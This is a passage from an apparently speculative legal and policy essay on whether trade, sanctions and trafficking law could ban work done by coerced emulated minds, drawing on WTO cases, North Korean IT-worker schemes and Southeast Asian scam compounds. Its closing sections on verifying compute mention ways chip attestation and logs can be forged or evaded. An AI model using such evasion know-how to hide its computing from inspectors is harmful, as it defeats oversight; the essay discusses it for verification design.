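The law also has to make someone responsible for the import. A file may pass through a cable operator, a cloud company and a payment processor, none of which is likely to know who wrote it. The business that buys the work is the best choice, because it picked the seller and can refuse to sign a contract unless the seller provides records of who does the work. When consumers buy directly, the online store could be responsible instead.

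The law would then need a substitute for stopping goods at the port. Officers can hold a shirt before anyone wears it, but a customer can use a program within seconds of its arrival. The law could require the buyer to file a declaration, before its first payment under a contract, stating who does the work and where. If officials later found forced labor, they could order the buyer to stop using the work and paying for it, much as governments enforce financial sanctions. The trade commission has been able to issue cease-and-desist orders since 1974, and its order against ClearCorrect was one. Such an order could require the buyer to delete its copies of software, but it would have to forbid the buyer from deleting copies of the engineer.

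The table applies current laws to the firm's four products, assuming the engineer counts as a forced worker. The last column holds only for customers large enough to fall under the directive.

| Product | US Section 307 | EU Forced Labour Regulation | EU due diligence directive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software files | Probably not covered | Possibly covered if sold, probably not if rented | Covered |
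| Live technical help | Not covered | Not covered | Covered |
| Machines built from her designs | Unclear | Unclear | Covered |
| Copies of the engineer | Probably not covered | Probably not covered | Covered, including the customer's own treatment of them |

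## Would world trade rules allow such a ban?

World trade rules would probably let a country refuse work done by mistreated emulations, if it held its own employers to the same standard and admitted work from any foreign employer who met it. The closest precedent is a European ban on seal products, which the World Trade Organization (WTO) accepted in principle in 2014 as a way to protect public morals. The WTO has never ruled on whether a country may refuse goods because they were made with forced labor, so the case for an emulation ban relies on analogy.

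### When two pumps are alike

Under GATT, the WTO's agreement on goods, a member may not favor one member's products over like products from another, or treat imports worse than like products made at home. It also may not ban imports unless an exception applies.

Suppose free engineers designed one pump, and emulations threatened with deletion designed a physically identical one. Whether a country may admit one and refuse the other depends first on whether they are "like" products. WTO tribunals usually compare physical properties, uses, tariff classification and consumers' tastes. Only consumers' tastes could distinguish these pumps, and only if buyers cared who designed them.

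Trade lawyers have argued for decades about whether otherwise identical products can count as "unlike" because they were made differently. In 1991 a GATT panel found that the United States could not ban Mexican tuna for being caught with nets that killed dolphins, since the nets did not change the tuna itself. GATT members never adopted the panel's report. Critics of the ruling reply that nothing in the agreement rules out distinctions based on production and that many consumers care about them. Defenders fear that if countries could draw such distinctions freely, a rich country could shut out the products of any country whose laws it disliked. A legislature would be safer assuming that the pumps are alike and that its ban will need an exception.

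The seal case made this assumption even safer. The WTO's Appellate Body, its highest tribunal, held that a rule breaks the equal-treatment obligations if it harms the competitive chances of some countries' products, even if it names no country and has a good reason. In *Sealing the Deal*, an article for the American Society of International Law, Howse, Langille and Sykes object that very many ordinary safety and environmental rules would fail this test. An emulation ban would almost certainly fail the test because it would mostly affect products from permissive countries.

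### Prison labor and public morals

Article XX(e) of GATT makes an exception for measures "relating to the products of prison labour". A country that uses this exception does not have to prove that its ban is necessary. But the WTO has not ruled on whether the exception covers forced labor outside prisons.

It could be argued that Article XX's exception for products of prison labor covers the work of an engineer locked in a computer. In 1998 the Appellate Body read another old phrase in Article XX, "exhaustible natural resources", to include sea turtles, on the ground that its meaning could develop over time. A lawyer might say the same of "prison". The argument against seems stronger, because no court has sentenced the engineer and the governments that drafted GATT in 1947 chose a narrow term when a broader one was available. The ILO's convention on forced labor was already 17 years old.

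Paragraph (a) is more promising because it covers measures "necessary to protect public morals", meaning a community's standards of right and wrong. A tribunal weighs how important the moral aim is, how much the measure contributes to it and how much the measure restricts trade. It then asks whether a less restrictive measure is reasonably available and would achieve the aim equally well. A measure that passes must still satisfy the opening clause of Article XX, which forbids arbitrary or unjustifiable discrimination and disguised restrictions on trade.

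### The European seal ban

In 2009 the EU banned the import and sale of seal products, except those from hunts by Inuit and other indigenous communities, those from hunts that manage marine resources, and those that travelers bring in for their own use. Canada and Norway complained to the WTO. The WTO's summary, *EC – Seal Products* (2021), dates the panel's report to November 2013 and the Appellate Body's to May 2014.

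The EU argued that Europeans thought it wrong to buy the products of cruel killing, without having to argue that seals have rights. As evidence, it could point to the text and history of its own law, including a European Commission proposal that described many letters and petitions. The panel found that the ban had two moral aims, to keep Europeans from taking part in the cruelty as consumers and to reduce the number of seals killed inhumanely. *WTO Seals* (2014), a post on a trade law blog, describes the first aim as protecting citizens from "complicity".

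Canada objected that the EU tolerated comparable suffering in its own slaughterhouses and deer hunts. The Appellate Body replied that a country need not address similar moral concerns in the same way. It also held that the EU did not have to identify a risk to public morals, because methods for measuring health risks are of little help with morals.

This reasoning would help a banning country a lot. The country would have to show that its public sincerely regards the treatment of emulations as wrong, and domestic criminal laws and parliamentary debates would be good evidence of that. It would not have to persuade a tribunal that an emulation is a person, or perhaps even that she is conscious. The American state laws against AI personhood would be evidence against such a public concern. The complaint that a welfare test would protect an emulated engineer better than a Bangladeshi seamstress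 resembles Canada's failed objection. It may be a good political argument, but it would probably not defeat the ban at the WTO.

The analogy with seals is weaker in one respect, because Canada and Norway did not argue that seals feel nothing. A permissive country could bring experts who said that emulations feel nothing, and a tribunal might then be less willing to defer to public opinion in the importing country.

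The EU's evidence that the ban worked was weak. The panel could not tell from the trade figures how much the ban had reduced the number of seals killed, so it relied mainly on how the ban was designed to operate. The Appellate Body said the basis for the findings about world demand "appears quite tenuous", but upheld them. A country defending an emulation ban might therefore not need to prove that fewer emulations were suffering.

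Canada and Norway also proposed a milder measure, under which the EU would admit products certified as coming from humane hunts. The panel thought strict certification would be very hard to enforce on a seal hunt, and lenient certification would achieve little. Either kind might revive the market and cause more inhumane deaths in total. The Appellate Body agreed that certification was not a reasonable alternative, partly because costs to hunters and sellers could count as well as those to the government.

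The EU could exclude even products from humanely killed seals. By the same reasoning, a country might refuse all work from a firm that mistreats any of its copies, including work by the copies it treats well. But if inspectors could reliably check how an emulation was treated, certification would be a workable alternative, and refusing the work of well-treated emulations would be harder to justify.

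The ban failed because of its exceptions. Nearly all of Greenland's seal products qualified under the indigenous exception, while the great majority of Canadian and Norwegian products did not. The Appellate Body found that the EU had applied this exception in a way that discriminated unjustifiably. Howse, Langille and Sykes identify three faults: the EU had not tried to improve animal welfare in indigenous hunts, its vague wording could admit products from hunts that were really commercial, and it could have done more to help Canadian Inuit use the exception. The exception for marine management also broke the rules, because it favored products from inside the EU. In 2015 the EU removed that exception, added welfare conditions to the indigenous one and kept the ban.

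The Appellate Body did not decide whether a country may use public morals to regulate conduct that takes place entirely abroad. Canada and Norway had accepted that the EU's consumers gave it enough connection to the seal hunts. A ban on emulated work should therefore be justified explicitly by what a country's own residents buy.

### Services and the gambling case

The engineer's live technical help falls under GATS, a separate WTO agreement on services. It counts as "cross-border supply", with the supplier in one country and the customer in another. As a rule, a member must treat suppliers from all other members alike, but it has to open its market only in the sectors it has listed. A banning country that had listed engineering without limits on cross-border supply would need an exception to refuse the engineer's help. A country that had never listed engineering could refuse the help, as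 long as it did so equally for every country. *A Turning Point for Digital Trade Policy* (Jose, 2026) notes that many developing countries have made relatively limited commitments on cross-border supply. WTO members have never settled whether electronic transmissions are goods or services, so the firm's software could fall under either agreement.

A country may have agreed to open more of its markets than it realizes. In 2003 Antigua and Barbuda, where many online betting companies were based, complained to the WTO about three US federal laws that kept those companies from serving American customers. The United States denied that it had ever agreed to open its gambling market, but the WTO's tribunals found that it had, under a heading for recreational services. They also treated a complete ban on remote supply as a quota of zero, which the commitment did not allow. Our World Is Not for Sale,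 a network that campaigns against such trade rules, warned that under this reading even a ban that applies equally to domestic and foreign suppliers breaks the agreement. This is correct about the commitment itself, so a country that has made one would need to rely on the exceptions in GATS to defend a ban.

Article XIV(a) of GATS allows measures necessary to protect public morals or maintain public order. The United States defended its laws against remote gambling by arguing that such gambling encouraged money laundering, fraud and gambling by children. The panel thought the United States should first have consulted Antigua about other solutions. In 2005 the Appellate Body disagreed and found that the United States had shown its laws to be "necessary", according to the WTO's record of its conclusions.

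The United States still lost part of the case because it could not show that it applied its moral objection to remote betting equally to everyone. According to the law firm Cleary Gottlieb, another American statute appeared to permit remote betting on horse races across state lines, but only through companies established in the United States. The government did not fix this, and in 2007 an arbitrator allowed Antigua to suspend up to $21 million a year of its obligations to protect American intellectual property.

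GATS has no exception for prison labor. Public morals is therefore the only ground that could plausibly cover everything the engineering firm sells.

### How to draft a ban that could survive

The seal and gambling cases suggest that a tribunal would accept the aim of an emulation ban more readily than its details. The ban would have to apply equally to domestic emulations. A country that refused work from foreign emulations who are reset every night, but let its own banks reset theirs, would repeat the mistake the United States made with horse-race betting in the gambling case. The EU's ban on forced-labor products is a better model than Section 307 because it also covers domestic goods. Section 307 covers only imports, and it bars those made by convicts even though the US constitution permits forced labor as punishment for a crime.

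The equal-treatment rule also applies to exemptions. Suppose the law exempts emulations who work in medical research, and nearly all the qualifying laboratories are domestic. An exporting country could compare this exemption to the one for Inuit hunts. The legislature could answer by limiting suffering inside the exempt laboratories too, and by letting foreign laboratories use the exemption on the same terms.

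The law's text should also explain its moral aim and name the acts it forbids, such as threatening a worker with deletion or editing her to accept suffering. A ban on "mistreatment" would leave foreign employers unsure what was forbidden and let officials favor suppliers from friendly countries.

Finally, any foreign employer who met the standard should be able to qualify, whatever the law of the country where its computers are. In the 1998 turtle case, the Appellate Body faulted the United States for refusing shrimp from boats that used the protective methods it required but whose governments had no program it had certified. A presumption against all emulated work from a permissive country, modeled on the Uyghur Act, would raise the same problem unless good employers could realistically rebut it. The banning country should help make that possible, for example by training and accrediting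 inspectors in permissive countries, much as the Appellate Body expected the EU to do more for Canadian Inuit.

### The protectionism objection

Exporting countries would suspect that the ban was really meant to protect jobs. They would have some reason to, since Congress passed Section 307 largely to shield American workers from competition. If a banning country had no emulations of its own, it could apply the same rule at home without restricting any domestic producer, and its human engineers would gain from every foreign rival it excluded. The EU likewise gave up little by taking a moral stand on seals, since few Europeans made a living from them.

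Howse, Langille and Sykes think the rules contain enough safeguards, because a country cannot invent a moral concern and the opening clause of Article XX prohibits disguised protectionism. These safeguards should block a law that exempts domestic firms. They are weaker when a country's moral concern is sincere but also helps its own firms, since the Appellate Body lets countries choose which moral concerns to act on.

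A better test of the country's motive would be whether it admits work from employers who comply. Suppose a human engineer costs $100 an hour, a mistreated emulation $1 and an emulation with proper rest $3. A country that cared about emulations would admit the $3 work, even though it would ruin nearly as many human engineers as the $1 work. If the country kept finding new reasons to refuse the $3 work, it would be protecting its engineers, which may be a legitimate aim but is not covered by the public morals exception.

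### The end of the pause on digital duties

In 1998 WTO members agreed to continue their practice of not charging customs duties on electronic transmissions. They renewed the agreement every few years, apart from lapses after failed conferences in 1999 and 2003, until it ended on March 30, 2026 at a ministerial conference in Cameroon. According to the US Trade Representative's *Press Release Regarding the WTO’s 14th Ministerial Conference* (2026), Brazil and Turkey blocked an extension to the end of 2030. Jose explains that they wanted a two-year extension, as in the past.

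Members have not revived the pause since. Turkey said in May that it would no longer block a temporary extension, but the WTO's General Council, which runs the organization between conferences, met on October 5 and 6 without reaching a decision, as Law360's *WTO General Council Meeting Concludes Without Decisions* reports. Since May 8, a group of 23 members, including the United States, has promised not to charge one another such duties. A larger, overlapping group of 67 has a broader agreement on electronic commerce that includes a permanent promise of the same kind. Its members have not been able to add the agreement to the WTO's rules, and in July the United States insisted that it is "not a WTO agreement", according to Trade β Blog's *US, Brazil join India, Pakistan in querying WTO status of e-commerce deal* (2026).

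The pause covered only tariffs. While it lasted, a country could not charge a duty on the engineer's software without breaking its promise, but the promise did not require it to let the software in. The promise was also only a political commitment, so members could not enforce it through WTO dispute settlement. Some members worried that a broad reading of the pause could expand their commitments on cross-border services. If a tribunal accepted that reading of a new agreement, the agreement could make bans on services harder to defend.

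The lapse gives countries another possible tool, a duty on emulated work high enough to cancel what the employer saves by denying rest. This would be a poor substitute for a ban, because an employer could pay the duty and continue the abuse. A duty only on work from permissive countries would also raise the problem of equal treatment again. Customs officials would have to establish what had arrived, where it came from and what it was worth. Jose lists this among the reasons such duties are hard to collect, and a ban would require much of the same information.

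### Other trade agreements and the missing appeal court

Many trade agreements outside the WTO contain a clause on digital products. The CPTPP, an agreement among Pacific countries and Britain, forbids its members to treat digital products from another member worse than other like digital products. Computer programs count as digital products, so the clause would cover the firm's software whether software is a good or a service. A ban would then raise the old dispute about production methods again, since two programs may be alike even if an emulation wrote one of them under threat. The CPTPP carries over the GATS exception for public morals, which gives a banning country a defense.

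Newer trade deals may not allow such a ban. Jose cites a study of tariff deals in which the United States sought promises on digital trade from nine trading partners under threat of higher tariffs. Some of the promises concern equal treatment of American digital products. Jose warns that countries joining arrangements without the usual exceptions may be giving up some of their freedom to act. If the United States became a permissive country, a partner that had promised equal treatment without an exception for public morals might have no legal defense for a ban. Governments that want to keep the option of protecting emulations could insist on the exception now, while they would have to give up little to get it.

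A country that broke these rules might face few consequences. The WTO's Appellate Body has heard no appeals since December 2019, when it was left without enough members because the United States had refused to approve new judges. The loser of a WTO case can therefore keep the ruling from taking effect by appealing it. *MC14 in Yaoundé* (Junio 2026) reports that 61 WTO members with about 60 percent of world trade have joined an interim arrangement for appeals among themselves. The EU belongs to it, but the United States does not.

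An American ban on emulated work could thus stay in force after a defeat at the WTO, while a European ban would face a binding ruling if the complaining country had also joined the arrangement. The empty appeals tribunal also hurts a country with a well-drafted ban. A permissive country that lost its case could appeal to the tribunal and retaliate with its own tariffs, leaving the banning country without a final ruling that its law was legal.

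## How have governments dealt with forced labor that produces digital work?

Governments have mostly fought digital forced labor with sanctions and laws against fraud and money laundering, and have seldom used forced-labor laws. They have acted most firmly when the work harmed their own citizens or paid for weapons. The hypothetical engineering firm would give them less reason to act, because its customers get honest work at a good price. Financial sanctions would probably be the best tool against it, since they cover services as well as goods, but a government would first have to identify the firm.

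### Prisoners in online games

In *China used prisoners in lucrative internet gaming work*, Vincent (2011) told the story of Liu Dali, a former detainee at the Jixi labor camp in northeastern China. Liu broke rocks and dug trenches by day, and at night had to play online games such as World of Warcraft. Players call this work gold farming: repeating dull tasks in a game to earn virtual money, which someone sells to other players for real money.

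Liu said that 300 inmates played in 12-hour shifts and that the camp sometimes made more than $900 a day from them, or about $3 per inmate (Scientific American, *Chinese Prison Inmates Forced to Moonlight as World of Warcraft "Gold Farmers" for Guards*). He also said that guards beat him with plastic pipes for missing his quota (Boing Boing, 2011).

The camp hardly needed to hide the forced labor from its customers, because a player who bought the gold only saw it arrive in the game. The company that ran the game might have noticed accounts active at all hours, but it could not have seen that guards were forcing people to play.

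Liu also had to assemble car seat covers, which the camp exported to South Korea and Japan. If the camp had shipped them to the United States, Customs could have stopped them under Section 307, but that law probably does not cover virtual gold. No government appears to have used any law against the gaming work. In 2009, China began requiring companies that transferred virtual currency to register, according to BetaNews' *Chinese prisoners forced into WoW "goldmining" scheme, says detainee*, but that rule did not concern labor. Liu suspected that other camps also forced prisoners to do gaming work. The evidence is mainly his testimony, which he could give only after leaving the camp.

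### North Korean technology workers

North Korean technology workers take remote jobs at foreign companies under false names, and their government keeps most of the pay. Some work from North Korea and others from abroad, mainly China. The Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team's *The DPRK’s Violation and Evasion of UN Sanctions* (2025), a report by 11 countries, estimates that the workers earned $350 million to $800 million in 2024. American officials tend to quote the top of this range. The US Treasury's *Treasury Sanctions Facilitators of DPRK IT Worker Fraud Targeting U.S. Businesses*, for example, gives nearly $800 million.

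The monitoring team reports that each worker typically has a quota of at least $10,000 a month and may keep as little as 5 to 10 percent of what he earns. *North Korean IT workers forced into brutal workloads, surveilled 24/7* (Ji, 2025) describes interviews that the South Korean human rights group Pscore held with former workers. They worked more than ten hours a day, often at night, under constant surveillance. They could take one walk a day and were sometimes allowed out once a week. Team leaders humiliated those who missed their quotas and beat some of them.

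One former worker told Pscore that even a 5 percent share was a lot of money in North Korea, so some people may have wanted these jobs. But a worker who accepts a job and then cannot leave it is still in forced labor under the ILO's definition. The US government's *2025 Trafficking in Persons Report* treats North Koreans sent to work abroad as victims of state-sponsored forced labor.

The workers conceal themselves by using stolen identities and helpers in the employer's country. The Justice Department's *Two U.S. Nationals Sentenced for Facilitating Fraudulent Remote Information Technology Worker Schemes* describes how Matthew Knoot ran a "laptop farm" at his homes in Nashville. American companies thought they had hired Andrew M. and mailed his laptops to Knoot's address. Knoot installed software that let a North Korean in China control the laptops, so the work seemed to come from Nashville.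 The companies paid more than $250,000 in about a year.

The FBI and private security firms have uncovered most of the known schemes while looking for impostors, by investigating false identities, suspicious logins and payments. Outsiders have learned about the workers' treatment largely from people who escaped.

In the largest recent American operation, in September 2026, the FBI searched or took other action at more than 40 homes in Texas and seized about 187 laptops and other devices. The Justice Department (2026) announced the raids in October, together with charges in Ohio over a scheme that affected more than 70 American companies and brought in about $3 million. The FBI counted 14 people charged and two arrested. Knoot and a New York man, Erick Prince, had each received 18 months in prison that May for separate schemes that affected nearly 70 companies and earned more than $1.2 million,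 becoming the seventh and eighth laptop farmers sentenced in five months. In a larger case, two men helped place North Koreans at more than 100 companies, using at least 80 stolen identities and earning over $5 million (Justice Department, *Two U.S. Nationals Sentenced for Facilitating Fraudulent Remote Information Technology Worker Scheme*).

Together these cases account for a little over $9 million earned over several years, which is less than 3 percent of the low estimate for 2024 alone. The prosecutions may deter helpers, but they have stopped only a small part of the business. The Justice Department says the workers have responded to better detection by recruiting more Americans and sometimes subcontracting whole jobs to people from other countries.

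The United States presumes that North Korean labor is forced, but the presumption applies to imported goods, so it has been of little use against code. Prosecutors have instead charged wire fraud, money laundering and identity theft, and the Treasury has used sanctions, all of which treat the workers as offenders. Greig (2026) reports in *US sanctions Russians, North Koreans for laundering IT worker earnings* that in October 2026 the Treasury sanctioned six workers by name, along with their managers and money launderers. One part of the US government is punishing people whom another part describes as victims of forced labor. Pscore argues that governments should recognize them as victims. Some workers have also stolen data or extorted their employers, and governments have good reason to stop them, but they could do so while still taking the coercion into account.

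### The scam compounds

In Southeast Asia, criminal groups hold people in guarded compounds and make them defraud strangers online, often by faking romance or promoting false investments. UN Geneva's *UN report exposes torture, rape in Southeast Asia’s multi-billion-dollar scam centres* (2026) cites credible estimates that at least 300,000 people work in the region's scam operations. That figure includes people who joined willingly. In 2023, the UN cited estimates that at least 120,000 people in Myanmar and around 100,000 in Cambodia might be held and forced to run scams, according to the UNOG Newsroom.

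The treatment closely resembles what the engineering firm does to its copies. A man from Thailand had to bring in $9,500 a day or face fines, beatings or sale to another compound. Managers tortured members of low-performing teams in front of the other workers at morning assemblies. Many workers also owed "debts" that grew after they arrived.

The target of a scam sees only messages from an invented lover or adviser, and the money passes through other people's bank accounts and cryptocurrency. Survivors have provided much of the evidence about what happens inside the scam compounds. Some relatives learned what was happening when traffickers video-called them and abused the captives on camera to get a ransom.

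Raids on scam compounds have freed thousands of people, including about 7,000 on the border between Thailand and Myanmar in February 2025. Cambodia reports acting against 972 sites and repatriating 23,760 foreigners between July 2025 and October 2026 (Xinhua, *972 sites raided, 23,760 foreigners deported in Cambodia's anti-scam operations*, 2026). It has also indicted 5,032 suspects and put them in pre-trial detention. These are the government's own figures, and they do not separate victims from willing scammers. The UN warns that compounds often reopen or move after a raid. It also found that authorities detain many victims, fine them for visa violations or prosecute them for scams they were forced to commit. *Takeaways from AP's report on stranded workers after Cambodia's crackdown* (Associated Press, November 2026) describes workers the crackdown left stranded.

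The United States set up a Scam Center Strike Force in November 2025, according to the Justice Department, and has relied mainly on fraud charges, seizures and sanctions. By spring 2026 the government had restrained more than $701 million in cryptocurrency and seized 503 fake investment websites and a Telegram channel that recruited trafficking victims, according to The Hacker News (2026). In April it sanctioned the Cambodian senator Kok An, whom PBS describes as the most prominent target in that round. In the latest round, on November 19, it sanctioned a compound operator, two of his companies and two militia commanders in Myanmar. Newsroom America's *Treasury Sanctions Cambodian Scam Center Operator and Burma Militia Commanders* (2026) reports that the Treasury acted under a March 2026 executive order against cybercrime and fraud. The order's title refers to schemes "Against American Citizens",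 which suggests that it is mainly meant to protect the people who lose money.

In November 2025 a Philippine court sentenced Alice Guo, a former mayor, to life in prison for trafficking in connection with a compound in her town. Police had raided the compound in 2024 after a Vietnamese worker escaped and asked for help.

### Sanctions on named persons and firms

When the Treasury sanctions a firm, Americans generally may not pay it or receive "funds, goods, or services" from it. The ban also covers any company in which sanctioned persons together own at least half. The Treasury can impose civil penalties even on a customer that did not know it was dealing with a sanctioned firm. Section 307 allows an American company to buy live technical help from the engineer, but the purchase would be unlawful if the Treasury sanctioned the engineering firm.

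Congress generally does not let the president use emergency economic powers to block imports of information, such as books, films and recordings. The Treasury's regulations do not extend this exemption to material that does not yet exist when the buyer orders it. The president should therefore still be able to block live help and custom designs, but the firm might argue that a finished manual or a collection of standard drawings is exempt.

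A government also needs legal grounds to name the firm in sanctions. The Global Magnitsky Act of 2016 lets the United States freeze the assets of foreigners responsible for serious human rights abuses. In September 2024 the Treasury sanctioned Ly Yong Phat, a Cambodian senator and businessman, under this program over the abuse of trafficked workers in scam centers. This is probably the best precedent for sanctioning the engineering firm, because the Treasury acted over the workers' treatment and not only the fraud. Congress would probably still have to extend the program to emulations, because the act covers abuses of human rights.

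Firms evade sanctions much as they evade the entity list. The Prince Group, a Cambodian company accused of running hundreds of scam compounds, moved money to shell companies, relatives and assistants after the first sanctions. In November 2026 the Treasury had to sanction four more people and 41 more companies in a third round, according to *US issues more sanctions against Prince Group scam center affiliates* (Greig, 2026).

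Silingardi (2026), in *Unilateral human rights sanctions*, argues that such sanctions stigmatize abusers more reliably than they change their behavior, and that they work only with exceptional coordination between countries. This is a serious objection, but sanctions might work better against the engineering firm than against a crime syndicate. A firm that sells to banks and carmakers needs a good reputation, and like Top Glove it may reform rather than lose those customers. Sanctions would give it a reason to reform only if the government stated what it had to change and took it off the list once it did.

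### Helpers, payment companies and networks

Prosecuting a helper like Knoot requires a person within the country's reach and a crime to charge. The engineering firm doesn't need such a helper while it can sell its work openly. If a country banned the work, the firm might hire someone there to pass the engineer off as a human employee working from home, and prosecutors could then use existing fraud laws. But if the customer knew the truth, there might be no fraud, so the ban would need its own penalties for buyers and intermediaries.

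Governments and payment companies can block the money without catching anyone. In October 2025 the United States cut the Cambodian financial group Huione off from its financial system, after finding that a subsidiary had laundered stolen cryptocurrency for North Korean hackers. Cambodia's central bank had already declined to renew the subsidiary's license, but the monitoring team reports that the subsidiary kept operating. The company that issues Tether, a digital currency tied to the dollar, can also freeze balances.

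These measures work only if someone knows which accounts to block. *Assessing the MSMT’s DPRK IT Worker Threat Report* (2025), published by the North Korea analysis site 38 North, praises the monitoring team's detail but objects that the team lists many separate ways of moving money without showing how they fit together, so officials cannot tell which intermediaries matter most and which the North Koreans could easily replace. The engineering firm's payments would at first be much easier to find, because ordinary customers would pay its invoices by bank transfer. A bank could block those transfers as soon as the government named the firm, though it could not tell from an invoice how the firm treated its engineers.

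Network companies have helped voluntarily. During a "Disruption Week" in 2026, private companies interrupted millions of social media, email and internet accounts used by scammers in Southeast Asia, according to the IRS's *Scam Center Strike Force announces results* (2026). Those companies had a commercial reason to act, because scams drive away their users. They would have little reason to cut off an engineering firm that paid its bills, so a government would probably have to order them to. The government should be careful about giving that order, because the engineer might need the same connection to ask for help.

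### What governments buy

A government can refuse to buy work done by forced labor without banning others from buying it. American federal contracting rules forbid contractors, their subcontractors and their agents to use forced labor in performing a contract, whether for goods or services. For larger contracts that involve work abroad, the contractor must also have a plan to prevent trafficking and certify every year that, as far as it knows, it has found no violations or has dealt with any it found. A contractor that breaks the rules can lose the contract and the right to bid for others.

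Procurement would be a good place to begin protecting emulations. The US government spends roughly $750 billion a year on contracts, and it can require bidders to disclose who does the work before it pays them. The rule would cover live help and custom software. Contracts for off-the-shelf goods do not require the prevention plan, so the firm's standard software might need a stricter rule. A government also does not need to know the firm's name in advance, because every bidder has to answer the same questions.

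However, contractors may not know the answers, or may lie. Certification also tends to produce the same questionnaires and audits as the due diligence laws, unless officials check some of the answers themselves. And the rule covers only work under government contracts, so the firm could again use separate supply lines unless the government refused to buy from any company that mistreats emulations.

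EU rules are narrower in that they require public buyers to exclude bidders for human trafficking only after a conviction, and a permissive country would not convict a firm for treating emulations in a way that its own law allows.

### Suing those who benefit

American trafficking law makes it a crime to obtain a person's "labor or services" through force, threats of serious harm or similar means. Because it covers labor and services, it can apply whether or not data counts as goods. If the law counted the engineer as a person, a threat to delete her would almost certainly be a threat of serious harm. Prosecutors can charge forced labor committed abroad if the offender is an American citizen or permanent resident, or is present in the United States.

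The same law lets victims sue the person who forced them to work for damages. They can also sue anyone who knowingly benefited from taking part in a venture, if that person knew or should have known that the venture was using forced labor. This seems to offer a way to reach the firm's customers in the banning country, who have money and can't easily move.

*Doe v. Apple* (2024) severely limits that possibility. Former child miners from the Democratic Republic of the Congo and relatives of children who had died sued Apple, Alphabet, Dell, Microsoft and Tesla, whose products contain cobalt. They argued that the companies had joined a venture with their suppliers and profited from forced labor in the mines. The federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., rejected the claim. It held that taking part in a venture means sharing in a common undertaking, with its risks and possible gains. Buying an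 unspecified amount of cobalt through a global supply chain did not qualify, because a victim has to show more than an ordinary transaction between a buyer and a seller.

The ruling has some justification, because without it almost anyone who bought a phone battery for resale might have to defend a lawsuit. But it means that large buyers face little risk of liability under this law, even if they have good reason to suspect forced labor among their distant suppliers. A manufacturer that buys the engineering firm's machines, or a company that buys the firm's standard software, would probably be safe.

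A closer relationship could lead to liability. In 2023 another federal appeals court allowed a trafficking victim to sue the software company Salesforce, which she accused of giving tailored support to Backpage, a website that traffickers used to advertise victims. By the same reasoning, a cloud company that helped the engineering firm run its threatened copies might be taking part in the venture. A customer might also be taking part if it shared the firm's profits or set the quotas that the copies feared missing. A customer that ran the engineer on its own computers and threatened her would be liable even without taking part in a venture, because it would itself be forcing her to work.

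The law would therefore fit the sale of the engineer better than the sale of her work. But it depends on a victim who can come forward. Liu left his camp, and some North Koreans and captives in the compounds escaped, but a copy of the engineer may never get a message out. Even if she did, a court would have to accept her as a person, and the firm could delete her before trial. Courts have also disagreed about whether victims can sue over forced labor abroad. Congress could settle these legal questions and let a guardian sue on her behalf, as adults do for children, but the guardian would still need evidence of what the firm had done to her.

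## Could anyone find out how an emulation was treated?

A customs officer who had only the finished work could learn almost nothing about how an employer treated the emulation that produced it, but an inspector with full access to the employer's computers could learn much more. Tools for verifying computation improved quickly in 2025 and 2026, but they require the cooperation of whoever controls the machines, and none would yet be reliable against a government that wanted to hide abuse. A country with an import ban would probably have to make the seller prove good treatment, as the United States does with goods from Xinjiang.

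### What an inspector would need to know

Cotton keeps a chemical trace of where it grew, but a finished file need not contain any record of its maker. If a rested copy of the engineer and a terrified one write the same control program, no test of the files can show which copy wrote them. A frightened engineer might make more mistakes, but the firm could have another copy correct them before the sale.

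Evidence of how an emulation was treated has to come from the computers where it worked. An inspector would need to know which mind ran, whether anyone had edited it, how many copies there were, how fast they ran, what threats they faced, and whether the firm later paused, reset or deleted them.

Threats are especially hard to establish because the firm may have made them long ago. Suppose it threatened the engineer for a year, saved her state and now starts every new copy from that file. Each copy remembers the threats and works in fear, although nobody threatens her now. The inspector would need records of her history back to the original brain scan, much as Customs wants records tracing solar panels back to the raw material.

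### Signed records from chips

Some processors can already produce an attestation, a signed record of the program they are running. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes it as a "signed measurement of the software loaded at launch". The measurement changes if anyone alters the software, and the manufacturer vouches for the signature. A foreign customer can check the attestation without visiting the data center.

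Attestation could show that the firm's chips had started an approved program for running emulations. That program might limit the emulations' speed and keep a log that the firm could not change. But a measurement taken at launch does not cover what the emulated engineer sees and hears afterwards, so a manager's threat would go undetected unless the program recorded it. Attestation also does not cover chips that the firm hides.

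Attestation requires the firm to use suitable chips and the customer to trust their manufacturer. Song (2026) objects in *FlashProve-Next* that attestation shifts trust to the manufacturer's keys and firmware, and that it doesn't cover Google's TPUs or Amazon's Trainium. It is also vulnerable to physical attacks. *TEE Anchor* (2026) describes two, disclosed in 2025, in which someone extracts secrets by inserting a device between a computer's memory and its socket. An employer that obtained a chip's signing key could forge its attestations. Such attacks are harder in a guarded data center, but the guards may work for the employer.

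Chips could also report their approximate location, which would help if a ban applied to particular countries. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) warns that a stolen key would let someone fake the location too. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) says that attestation good enough for regulators still needs research.

### Logs, network taps and power meters

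Companies that sell access to AI models already log how much computing each request uses, mainly for billing. In *Beyond Training*, Ansari (2026) rates such logs as ready for use. But the company writes the logs itself, so an abusive employer could falsify them.

*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś et al., 2026) proposes a log that would be harder to falsify. Devices on every cable between a data center and the outside world would compute fingerprints of all the data passing through and give inspectors only the fingerprints. Inspectors could later pick some at random and demand the original data for checking at a secure facility. If one record in a thousand were false, 3,200 random checks would have a 96 percent chance of finding at least one. If only one in a million were false, the chance would fall to about 0.3 percent, and a single threat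 to an emulation might take up only one record.

An emulated overseer could also threaten an emulation inside the data center, so the threat might never cross the cable. Cankaya and colleagues acknowledge that their device would stop a firm from secretly exporting results but would not directly prevent hidden work. They also leave open which work should be legal. The device would require the firm to store all the original data and someone to watch the building for other connections.

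Power meters could help find hidden work. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) suggest checking whether a data center's declared uses account for all the computing that its power use implies. If a firm declared 100 copies at human speed but used enough power for 1,000, it would have to explain the difference. The meter could not show how many copies were running, however, because ten copies at 100 times human speed would need roughly as much computing as 1,000 at human speed.

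Baker and colleagues think states could eventually combine such methods with whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence work. They expect that the technical methods can be evaded until research advances substantially. They consider only operations that use thousands of AI chips for months, so a small employer of emulations might escape notice.

Inspectors of AI models would also rerun some of the recorded work to confirm that the declared program produces the recorded output. Doing this to an emulation could be cruel, because on Bostrom and Shulman's view of repeated runs, replaying an hour of the engineer's terror would make her live through another hour of it. Inspectors should read the records first and rerun her only if they have no other way to settle an important question.

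### Proofs that a program ran

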